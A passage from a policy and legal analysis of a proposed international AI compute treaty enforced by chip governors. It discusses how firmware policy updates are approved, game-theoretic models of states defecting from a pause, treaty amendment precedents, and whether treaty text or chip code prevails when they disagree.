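Approvers could also restrict what future updates may contain. A numerical restriction, such as a permanent lower bound on the training limit, is fairly simple.

The restrictions states would most want are much harder to write. Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG included a permanent ban on updates that made chips report to an authority. To enforce it, engineers would need a formal language for policies and an exact definition, in that language, of reporting to an authority. They would also need a layer of firmware that nobody could update and that was correct from the first day. A language flexible enough to express unforeseen rules might be too complicated for anyone to prove what policies written in it can do.

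Fairness is even harder to define. A cap on memory bandwidth might affect only one country's chips even if it names no country. Petrie and colleagues add that the governments with the power to write these restrictions might choose not to bind themselves.

A more practical restriction is a ratchet, which only lets rules become more permissive. In the simplest version, which needs no special code, approvers publish updates without expiry dates, and owners install the ones that give them more freedom. Owners don't have to fear that a later update will lock their chips, and if the signatories deadlock, the current rules stay in force.

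If the policy were written in Cedar, Cedar's policy comparison tool could automatically check a stricter version of the ratchet. Approvers would also have to check the firmware, because a new method of counting FLOP could tighten a limit without changing the policy's text.

Limits need to fall as algorithms improve, but a ratchet prevents this. It also lets owners refuse security fixes, including a fix for a flaw that let them exceed the limit. It therefore suits only an agreement that starts very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine such an agreement after a serious AI incident. It would ban all workloads above a moderate size, then add exceptions as people learn which workloads are safe. Governments might first install the restricted chips in data centres that run approved models, then move research to these chips after a general pause.

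Owners in this scheme who refuse updates could still be denied advanced models. Chips used for research could be programmed to send such a model only to chips with the newer firmware, which controls how people use the model. This gives owners a reason to update without locking any chips, but it doesn't affect models they already have.

States could avoid joint updates if each voluntarily locked its own chips into an agreed rule for a fixed period, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. Because no state would want to go first, they could take turns committing a small share of their chips at a time. They could also promise to renew well before the period ended, so that a missed renewal gave the others some warning. No state could threaten another's chips by refusing an update, but the limits would last only as long as each state kept renewing them.

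### When one bloc escapes and then blocks changes

The hardest case for the voting rules would be if, for example, the American bloc secretly freed its own chips from the limits and then refused to sign any change. At the speed the model draft assumes, 100,000 freed H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP during one three-month policy. The other two blocs would still have to stop each run at 10^24 FLOP.

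If extensions needed every signature, the American bloc could also shut down its rivals' chips by letting the policy lapse. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a shutdown could make enforcement unacceptable to many important states. Letting a majority extend the policy prevents this, since the other two signatories can keep their chips running, but it does not let them raise their own limits.

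The policy could include an escape clause that lets any two blocs lift the limits on their own chips after a breach. A governor cannot determine whether a breach has occurred, so in practice any two blocs could sign and leave at any time, though one bloc could not leave alone. In a treaty between two rivals, however, each would need the power to lift its own limits alone, and the agreement would then rely on verification.

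How quickly states can respond may determine whether they would agree to a pause at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind, both paused. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months after two years. With less time to respond, states must pay for more intensive monitoring, and in Gan's main example they stop finding it worthwhile after 18.9 months.

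That example assumes the leader can restart immediately after detecting the breach. A one-month delay brings the date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. By the same formula, a delay of more than about five months would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. A bloc that had to wait for its rival's signature, or build new chips without governors, could easily take longer to restart.

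Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the effect of delay doesn't depend on the exact dates. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the main scenario the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes computing power doubles every six months, but a treaty that controlled chip production could slow that growth.

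### Would states stay in?

Aarne and Petrie's stability model weighs staying in, worth 1, against cheating and starting a race. If *w* is the value of winning and *c* the chance of catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as *p*, the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, satisfies

*p* < 1 ÷ (*w* × (1 − *c*))

With *w* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, the right-hand side is 0.74. Aarne and Petrie round this to 75% in their main text, but at exactly 75% a state would gain very slightly by cheating. The main text also has a misprint. It describes winning as worth at least 1.5 times the status quo, when it should be at most 1.5 times, as in the appendix. A shortcut in the appendix wrongly implies that when winning is worth 1.5, states will stay in the agreement, whatever their chance of winning, once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 67%. The formula gives 33%, so this error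 understates how stable the agreement would be.

The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at 2 to 10 times the status quo, while a state content with its present position would put the value near 1. Aarne and Petrie base their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise this to 10% because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind and could also cause a great-power war.

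The results are sensitive to these choices. The last two rows below make small changes to the model.

| Assumptions | Highest chance of winning at which states stay in |
|---|---|
| Winning worth 1.5, 10% risk of catastrophe | 74% |
| Winning worth 1.5, 5% risk | 70% |
| Winning worth 2, 10% risk | 56% |
| Winning worth 2, 33% risk | 75% |
| First row, but defeat worth 0.3 instead of 0 | 68% |
| First row, but staying in worth 0.9 instead of 1 | 67% |

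Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed. Correcting this assumption makes cheating more attractive. The last row shows how deadlock could add to the problem. If outdated limits or repeated threats to let the policy lapse reduced the agreement's value by a tenth, a state would need noticeably less confidence of victory before leaving.

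In the model, cheating is also all or nothing, and any detected breach ends the agreement. Real states might do some suspicious research, refuse one inspection, or offer extra inspections to repair the damage. The model also leaves out the possibility that a winner with a large lead could slow down to reduce the risk.

Joining is a separate decision, because the leading state may already expect to win. With an 80% chance of winning and a prize worth 1.5, it would prefer the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17%. The trailing state could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

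Other models are less encouraging for evenly matched rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing and pausing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Its formulas imply that equal, well-informed rivals in a winner-takes-all race will both race if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In between, each will pause only if it expects the other to pause.

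If catastrophe is no worse than defeat, as Aarne and Petrie assume, these rivals would fall firmly in the group that races. One reason is that a pausing state in the model by Roussel and colleagues still has an even chance of winning later, which makes certain victory worth twice the status quo instead of 1.5 times. Another is that a state that races while its equal pauses has an 82% chance of winning, compared with Aarne and Petrie's 74%.

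Gan's model makes the harsher assumption that cheating is always advantageous if nobody responds in time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would need only 4.4 months to overtake. At Gan's main monitoring cost, the leader and follower could never sustain a pause, though they could begin one if monitoring cost half as much. All three models treat each state as a single decision-maker, and none includes a vote on an update. They can help negotiators judge how quickly a rival must be able to respond to cheating, but not how many signatories should have to approve an extension.

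## Does a signed policy update amend the treaty?

Suppose the approvers sign version 43, which cuts the training limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Governors check the signatures and start enforcing the lower limit. The states' legal obligations may not have changed, because the signatures prove only that certain keys signed a certain file. Whether the update also amends the treaty depends on the treaty's terms.

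### The default rule

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, supplies the rules that apply when a treaty has none of its own. Under Article 39, parties amend a treaty by agreement. They can consent as they would to a new treaty, including by ratification, a representative's signature or any other agreed means. Negotiators could therefore write that a digital signature on a policy file counts as consent. Without such a clause, a state could plausibly argue that its signature only certified the code and did not bind it to an amendment.

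Article 40 matters most to countries that hold no signing key. It gives every party to a multilateral treaty the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to join the negotiations, and an amendment does not bind a party that never accepts it. If Brazil belongs to the treaty but is not an approver, its legal limit after version 43 is still 10^24 FLOP, but its chips stop any run at 3 × 10^23, 70% below that limit.

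A country that joined later would be bound by the new limit in its relations with the states that had accepted it and by the old limit in its relations with Brazil, unless it declared otherwise. Two versions of a treaty can legally apply at once, but a governor has to apply a single limit to each run.

Article 41 lets some parties change a treaty just between themselves, unless the treaty forbids it. The change must not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could use this to accept a stricter limit than everyone else. They could hardly use it to raise their own limit to 10^25 FLOP, because the limit is meant to protect every party from the same danger.

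### Faster routes

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets parties adjust the permitted amounts and the timetable by consensus, but adding a chemical requires an ordinary amendment. If consensus fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. Parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

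One adjustment to the Montreal Protocol resembles an edit to a parameter file. The Meeting of the Parties' *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula that caps hydrochlorofluorocarbons. The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Proposals must circulate for six months before the meeting, so the process took at least 14 months. In that time, algorithms that become 3 times more efficient each year would improve 3.6-fold, and those that become 10 times more efficient would improve about 15-fold.

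Under SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, silence counts as consent to an amendment, a rule known as tacit acceptance. The 1960 version required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment. According to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The 1974 version therefore uses tacit acceptance, which Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, traces to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

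South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces the procedure in a schedule. A change to the technical annex is adopted by two-thirds of the governments voting. Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one year if the same majority chooses a shorter period. The change fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors. Changes to the main articles still need explicit acceptance.

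The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a slower and a faster procedure for changes, both set out in Article XV. A full amendment passes only if no state votes against it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. For technical changes to the annexes, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, which stands if no party objects within 90 days. If any party objects, a conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved technical change binds every party 180 days after notice.

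States first changed the Convention's list of chemicals in 2019, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia proposed five. CBW Events reports that the Council endorsed the first proposal in January and rejected Russia's in February. In April, Russia objected to the January decision and Burundi objected to the February one. Russia shifted its position after other states accepted an alternative Russian proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

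The conference approved both sets of changes in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 17 months after the Council's first recommendation. Without the objections, the first proposal could have taken effect in about nine months. The slower route at least gave Russia a reason to bargain instead of staying outside the new rule.

New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) on strategic nuclear arms, gave technical questions to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission could change the treaty's long technical protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. In the commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012), for example, the two delegations settled how much flight data from missile launches each side would provide. Even a technical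 commission can attract political attention. In *“New START” and Missile Defense*, Ford (2010) discussed the commission's possible connection to a larger dispute over missile defence.

| Route | What it can change | Who must agree | Delay after adoption | Can a party opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna default | Anything | Each state that is to be bound | None fixed | Yes, by not accepting |
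| Montreal adjustment | Amounts and dates for listed chemicals | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | Six months from notice | No |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Most of the technical annex | Two-thirds of those voting | At least 18 months | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Chemical annex change | The list of chemicals and technical details | Nobody objects, or the conference approves | 180 days from notice | No |
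| New START commission | Technical details that leave obligations unchanged | Both sides | As agreed | Either side can refuse |

### Bug fixes, thresholds and new bans

Aarne and Petrie expect that some updates will only keep the firmware consistent with rules that states have already agreed to. The Article IV pseudocode would need such an update because it mishandled restarted training runs. Correcting that error would not change anyone's obligations, so negotiators could leave it to a commission like New START's.

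The label "bug fix" is easy to abuse. If an update stops counting recomputed operations, a run that was just over the limit could become legal. A programmer might call this a bug fix, but it changes what a state may do. Lawyers would have to ask whether the treaty's text already settled the cases that the old and new versions of the policy treat differently.

Changing a threshold resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body revise thresholds, subject to the Executive Council's veto. This power needs bounds because, as Finke points out, raising a compute limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. The parties could ratify a range, such as 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and require a full amendment for any threshold outside it. They could also ratify a timetable of cuts at the start. The Montreal Protocol's present text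 sets such a timetable for chlorofluorocarbons, with cuts to a quarter of 1986 levels in 1994 and, with some exceptions, to zero in 1996.

The power to ban a new category of computation is harder to delegate. The model draft treaty does not limit the running of finished AI models, so a policy that capped it would create a duty no state had accepted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly needed the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons.

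States added whole families of chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list without ratification, but this did not widen the ban, because the Convention already prohibited any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The list mainly determines which chemicals face the strictest controls, declarations and inspections.

An AI treaty could copy this structure by ratifying a general ban and delegating the list of examples. The model draft comes close with its list of permitted training techniques, because the technical body could ban a technique from every run above 10^22 FLOP by removing it from the list. This is much faster than an amendment, but it gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the list. Legislatures may also hesitate to ratify a ban whose contents they cannot foresee.

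### What Washington and Beijing would have to do

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) records more than 20 hearings and a vote of 71 to 26, only six votes more than necessary. New START entered into force ten months after the presidents signed it. If each policy lasted three months, chips would go through at least three in that time.

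The Senate could instead consent once to a treaty that contains an adjustment procedure. Under the Montreal Protocol, it has voted on amendments but not on adjustments. Amendments take much longer. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, almost six years after the parties adopted it.

American courts may still refuse to treat a delegated change as law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make American law. A governor could halt a run without a court's involvement, but a company might sue the government that ordered it to install the governor.

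Congress can reduce that risk by legislating in advance. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the Protocol's parties speed up theirs. A similar law could direct the Commerce Department to adopt any new compute threshold within the ratified range.

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. The 2019 chemical changes were a smaller step. CBW Events notes that they required no new ratification from any state, though each state had to bring its own law into line. ChemLinked (2020) reports that China's industry ministry published a revised list of monitored chemicals for public comment in January 2020, five months before the treaty change took effect.

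That is encouraging for technical updates, but China gives up far less by accepting a list of nerve agents than it would by cutting its AI training. Officials in both countries could probably handle bug fixes and set thresholds within a ratified range on their own. A new category of ban would probably have to go back to the Senate and the Standing Committee.

### When a state objects

SOLAS can allow objections because one ship can follow the old rule while another follows the new one, though other governments need not honour the objector's safety certificates on the disputed point. A single worldwide chip policy would apply the same limits everywhere, so Brazil's chips would enforce the new limit even if Brazil had validly objected to version 43.

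The policy could instead vary by country. Each governor would then need a trusted record of its chip's location or owner. Developers in strict countries could also rent chips in the objecting country. Governors on the new policy could block data exchange with chips on the old one, much as ports can refuse a ship's certificate. This would isolate the objecting country but wouldn't stop it from training a larger model at home.

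Another part of SOLAS suits chips better. A government can exempt itself from a change for up to a year, and other governments must honour its certificates during that time. A policy could keep the old limit for such a country until a fixed date, which would give its developers time to adapt without making the country a permanent refuge from the new limit.

The Montreal and chemical weapons procedures allow no opt-out. The model draft is stricter, because even amendments to its main articles take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and the other parties can only make recommendations. The Vienna Convention permits this if states accept the clause when they join. But to avoid an amendment it disliked, a state would have to withdraw, which means giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. Countries outside the Council would have good reason to demand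 something like Montreal's rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups.

### When the chips change first

Treaty changes take effect after a delay so that governments can prepare, but a chip can install an update in minutes. If version 43 took effect at once and the legal change took six months, governors would halt runs that the treaty still allowed. A developer stopped at 5 × 10^23 FLOP could fairly complain that the run was legal.

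The approvers can avoid this by putting the legal date in the policy, so the governor applies the old limit before that date and the new one after it. With three-month policies, each update before that date would have to include the pending change, and auditors would need to check that it did. Conversely, a chip still running version 42 after the legal date would permit runs up to 10^24 FLOP until its policy expired, and its government would have to use other means to stop any that exceeded the new limit.

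Earlier treaties have treated work already under way leniently. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) acknowledges that the Convention did not set every deadline for facilities that already handled the chemicals added to the list in 2020. The OPCW, which administers the Convention, let declared facilities continue without a 180-day pause and gave them until 2 October to report any relevant changes. SOLAS applies new structural rules only to ships whose construction starts after the change. A governor cannot wait for a guidance note, so an AI treaty would have to settle how an update applies to work already under way before the update goes out.

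Approvers will sometimes want to update the policy on the chips before the law changes, for example after a sudden advance in algorithms. The Vienna Convention allows states to apply an amendment provisionally while they wait for ratification. Parties to the first START treaty could agree to observe a technical agreement temporarily, but only if it did not alter anyone's rights or obligations.

A state can normally end provisional application by announcing that it will not ratify. But if a chip requires every approver to sign a policy change and version 43 is already installed, the United States could not restore the old limit without China's signature. A provisional limit should therefore expire automatically, as the model draft's thirty-day emergency changes do.

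### Who may sign

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries because of their office. Anyone else generally needs a document called full powers, unless the states' practice shows that they intended not to require one. The person holding an approver's signing key is more likely to be a security official. If that official lacked authority, the signature would have no legal effect unless the state later confirmed it, but governors would already have installed the update.

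Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can rely on a specific restriction on its official's powers only if it told the other states about the restriction before the official signed. It usually cannot escape the update by showing that the signature broke its own law, unless the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. It can lose both arguments if it learns what happened and carries on as though the update were valid. A government that discovered an unauthorised signature would therefore have to protest quickly, even while its own chips were applying the update.

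The code could reflect these legal limits if each approver had two keys. Officials would use the first for bug fixes and for thresholds within the ratified range. Every other change would need the second key, which would stay locked away until the legislature had approved the change. Governors could then reject a limit outside the ratified range, such as 10^25 FLOP, if it carried only signatures from the first keys. They could not detect a new ban disguised as a bug fix, so auditors would still have to decide which key each update required.

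### Updates as evidence of what the treaty means

A policy update that doesn't amend the treaty can still affect how the treaty is interpreted later. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Suppose twelve successive policies over three years leave recomputation out of the count, although the word "done" in the model draft seems to include it. If China then insisted that recomputation should count, the United States could cite the twelve policies China had signed as evidence that both parties had agreed to exclude it.

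That evidence would be weaker against Brazil, which signed none of the updates. It would be stronger if Brazil had received the source code for each one and not objected. A short signed explanation with each update would be better evidence than code alone, because it could record that the approvers had considered the word "done" and agreed on its meaning.

States can change a treaty through practice only within limits. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that states should be presumed to be interpreting a treaty through their practice, not amending it. Recomputation is open to interpretation, but 10^24 cannot be read as 3 × 10^23, however many updates enforce the lower number. A state worried about setting a precedent could also declare with each signature that it was approving the code and taking no position on the treaty's meaning.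 If every state that signed did so, years of updates would be little evidence of how they understood the text.

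## Which governs when the treaty text and the chip's code disagree?

A chip follows its code, but a state's obligations come from the treaty. If programmers make a mistake in that code, the chip can halt a run that the treaty allows or continue one that it forbids.

### One failure in each direction

Suppose a developer has both inspectors' approval for a new model that needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the model draft's limit of 10^24. The cluster crashes halfway through, and engineers restart from a saved copy. If nobody has fixed the restart bug in the Article IV pseudocode, the governors apply the post-training limit of 10^23 and halt the run.

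At the speed the draft assumes, 1,000 H100s could have finished the second half in less than five days. The next quarterly policy update could be three months away. The developer's government could reasonably argue that an interrupted run is still one run and therefore legal. But that wouldn't entitle it to disable the governors, because tampering would probably breach the treaty's verification rules.

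The opposite failure could come from rounding. Suppose the governors count in units of a trillion operations and take a reading every hundredth of a second. At the same speed, an H100 performs 9.89 trillion operations in that time. If the programmer forgot to carry the remainder, each reading adds 9 units and loses 0.89. By the time the recorded total reaches 10^24 and the governors halt the run, the run has used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% more than the treaty allows.

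The state couldn't defend that run on the grounds that its chips permitted it. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP applies whether or not the chips block them. If officials discovered the error during the run, the model draft would require them to stop the run.

Even an honest mistake could give the other parties grounds to suspend the treaty. Article 60 can allow suspension after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The training limit is surely essential, so a rival that wanted to leave could cite a rounding error as its reason. The test ban's "whoops" clause dealt with a similar problem by excusing slight, unintended breaches.

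### Four possible rules

Negotiators could choose among four rules, which give different results in the two examples.

| Rule | The halted restart | The run that reached 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The text prevails | Legal, but needs a fix | A breach |
| The code prevails | Illegal | Legal |
| The code is presumed correct until corrected | Must wait for a correction | Excused until someone reports the error |
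| The code is an equally authentic version | Probably legal | Probably a breach |

If the treaty does not specify which governs, the text prevails over the code. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties in several languages, a translation counts as an authentic text only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. The drafters had human languages in mind, but it would be odd to give a computer program more authority than an unofficial translation.

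The code could still influence how people read the text. Article 31 requires them to give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. That context includes documents that all the parties accepted when they concluded the treaty, so if they attached the faulty pseudocode, a lawyer could use it to argue that a restart is a separate run. Earlier versions of the code might count as preparatory work, which Article 32 lets interpreters use to confirm a meaning or to resolve an ambiguity or an absurd result.

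One possible compromise is to make the code and the treaty text equally authentic. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that authentic versions mean the same thing. If ordinary interpretation doesn't resolve a difference, Article 33 requires the reading that best reconciles the versions, given the treaty's purpose. The International Court of Justice used this method in LaGrand (2001). The English version of its statute referred to temporary measures that "ought to be taken", while the French was closer to "must". The court relied on the statute's purpose to conclude that such measures were binding.

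In the restart case, the same method would probably favour treating the interrupted run as one run. In the rounding case, a limit of 10^24 cannot be reconciled with a program that allows 1.1 × 10^24, and the treaty's purpose favours the lower figure. A rule that the text prevails would give the same results, but under this method lawyers would have to interpret a program first, so the parties would lose the certainty that made code attractive.

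The parties could instead agree that the code prevails, since Article 33 lets them choose which version governs. Any state that found a flaw in the code would then have a legal right to exploit it. If every approver had to sign a policy change, that state could also block the repair.

### When a map prevailed over a treaty

States have had similar disputes about maps, which also turn a treaty's words into something more exact. In 1904 France, which then controlled Cambodia, agreed with Siam, now Thailand, that part of the border would follow a watershed. French officers drew a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, although Thailand later argued that the true watershed left it on the Thai side. Siam received the map in 1908, didn't object, and kept using it even after its own survey in the 1930s found a discrepancy.

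In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled that the temple was in Cambodia because Thailand had accepted the map through its conduct. A state that discovers a bug in a governor's policy but keeps installing updates without protest could similarly weaken its legal position.

The Treaty of Versailles avoided this problem in 1919 with a short clause that made the text final if an annexed map differed from it.

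### What happened to "code is law"

The most famous attempt to let code prevail was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Rodrigues (2019) writes in *Law and the Blockchain* that the fund promised all participants could rely on its code as unalterable "law". It raised $150 million worth of the currency ether in 2016.

The DAO's program paid out withdrawals before updating the user's balance. Somebody used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about $50 million according to Rodrigues and $60 million according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). If the code was the law, these withdrawals were arguably legal.

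Most of the people running Ethereum did not accept that. On 20 July 2016, about five weeks after the attack, they switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money. Opponents complained of conflicts of interest and a betrayal of the principle that "code is law", as Fortune (2016) reported. They kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which still operates.

The episode suggests that people may stop supporting a rule that code prevails after its first expensive mistake. It also shows that repairing code without an agreed procedure can leave two groups following different versions. Rival blocs could split similarly, each running its own policy. Ethereum's users could recover their money, but nobody can reliably recall an AI model after someone has copied it.

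In *Quoine*, a dispute about automated trading, the judges mostly left the computers' results in place. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also supplied most of its prices. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, so orders on the exchange gradually ran out. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for such a situation, when the normal price was about 0.04.

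The exchange's software then made 13 trades, buying ether for two customers at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel B2C2's trades. Quoine's contract described completed orders as irreversible, and the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm. To decide whether B2C2 had unfairly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had wanted to keep the software running and had not designed it to profit from other people's errors.

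Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. B2C2's programmer emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown.

Mance's test seems better suited to a treaty. Rival states would have examined and signed the policy together, so asking what its programmer knew would reveal little about a state that found the flaw a year later. The majority's concern with knowledge is still useful, because a state that didn't know about the rounding error deserves different treatment from one that planned a run to exploit it.

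### Reading and writing law as code

*Smart legal contracts: Advice to Government* (2021), by the Law Commission of England and Wales, recommends interpreting contracts written in code by asking what a reasonable person who understands the programming language would think the code told the computer to do. This "reasonable coder" would read the source code, not the machine instructions, and could consider the background to the agreement.

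In the Law Commission's example, a program should transfer 10 ether a week from Bob to Alice, but an unexpected upgrade to the programming language makes it transfer only 5. If code means whatever it does when run, Alice has no complaint, but a reasonable coder could say that the program was meant to send 10.

The test would help with only one of the two chip failures. A reasonable coder who saw the rounding error would probably conclude that the program was supposed to count every operation. But the restart rule plainly applies to any trained parameters, and the same coder might think this was deliberate. Arya (2021), in *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, also notes that translating code into English isn't enough, because an expert has to explain how the instructions work together.

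The Law Commission cites a British Supreme Court ruling about a tax return with a figure in the wrong box and a written explanation elsewhere on the form. The tax authority's computer couldn't read the explanation. The court ruled that a document in ordinary language means the same thing even if its recipient chooses to have a machine read it. By that reasoning, a treaty's words would mean the same thing whether inspectors or chip governors applied them, although the court expressly left computer languages out of its ruling.

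In the New Zealand study *Legislation as Code* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes recommended against parliaments passing laws as programs, because this would weaken the courts' role and give the executive too much power. They supported using computer models of law as long as the written law remained superior, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021).

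They also criticised a bill for a compulsory internet filter, which resembles a governor more than most of their examples do. The bill left officials to decide how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the procedures for challenging it. A treaty that postponed deciding who hears complaints about a governor would have the same defect.

Most people who work on coding legislation think the written text should remain the law. The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office reports that only a minority want code to be the official source.

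Even so, writing law as code can expose mistakes. In a 2021 paper, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language they designed for legislation. Programmers write the code next to the legal provision it implements, and they can write a general rule first and its exceptions separately, as statutes usually do. When Merigoux and his colleagues used Catala to code French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. It counted as a bug only because the statute had authority over the program.

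Benefits law is easier to encode than an AI treaty in one respect, because officials can check the results against many real families. With a governor's policy, an unusual case might first come up during a run worth millions of dollars.

### Certainty without a court

The case for giving code some authority is stronger between rival states than within one country. If a company and its government disagree about a statute, a court can settle it. The United States and China do not accept the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the court could hear their dispute only if both agreed. Even if it ruled, the judgment would not supply the signatures needed to update the chip's policy.

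Without a court to settle disputes, a rule that the text prevails can leave each government following its own interpretation. Code gives the same answer for every government. A developer can test a planned run before spending money on it, and a powerful state cannot get an exception from its own chips by arguing for one. States can also agree on a program's results before they know whom a doubtful case will favour.

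The case for letting the text govern is that the parties agreed to pursue a purpose, and programmers cannot foresee every situation. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* warns that coded rules may be too rigid to treat unforeseen cases fairly. For example, a new kind of chip might train models with analogue circuits and perform almost no operations that a governor could count. The text is also what legislatures ratify, and it is the only thing that countries without a signing key have agreed to.

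A sensible compromise would give the text final authority but let the code decide what happens during a dispute, except for runs that a state knows to be illegal. This is justified because a lawful run that halts can resume later from its saved copy, while a banned run that continues might produce a dangerous model before the dispute is settled.

### Writing the precedence clause

Among the issues the Law Commission advises parties to settle in advance are whether text or code takes precedence and who bears the risk of bugs, as DLA Piper's *Law Commission's advice on smart legal contracts* (2022) summarises. For an AI treaty, the clause might read:

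> If the policy code and this treaty differ, the treaty prevails. A run that the code halts shall remain halted until the parties correct the code or exempt the run. A state shall stop any run that this treaty forbids within 24 hours of discovering it, even if the code permits the run. A state does not breach this treaty by relying on the code without knowing of the error.

The last sentence prevents an honest mistake from ending the agreement, but it gives governments a reason not to look for bugs. The clause should therefore come with a duty to test the code and report any flaw. Investigators could check the developer's plans for evidence that it knew about a flaw. If a developer declared 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP but prepared enough training data for 1.1 × 10^24, it probably knew about the rounding error.

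The parties would also have to decide what to do with a model produced by an excused run. They could keep it under seal until the technical body had tested it, since the developer would benefit from the error if it could release the model immediately.

LexDAO (2022) proposed to Wyoming legislators a form on which a blockchain-based company would choose how much authority its code has, from several levels of "code deference". At the highest level, people would intervene only in emergencies, while at the lowest, an ordinary written agreement would govern and programs would help with tasks such as voting.

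The clause saying that the treaty text prevails over the code has to be in the treaty itself. Quoine posted a notice on its website that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the notice never became part of the contract. A statement in a programmer's manual that the treaty prevails could fail for the same reason.

### Agreeing on what counts as an error

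Article 79 of the Vienna Convention already sets out how to correct mistakes in a treaty's text, including differences between language versions. If the parties agree that there is an error, their representatives can initial a correction or exchange documents that set it out. If the treaty has a depositary (the state or organisation that keeps the official copy), the depositary proposes the correction, sets a deadline for objections, and makes the change if nobody objects.

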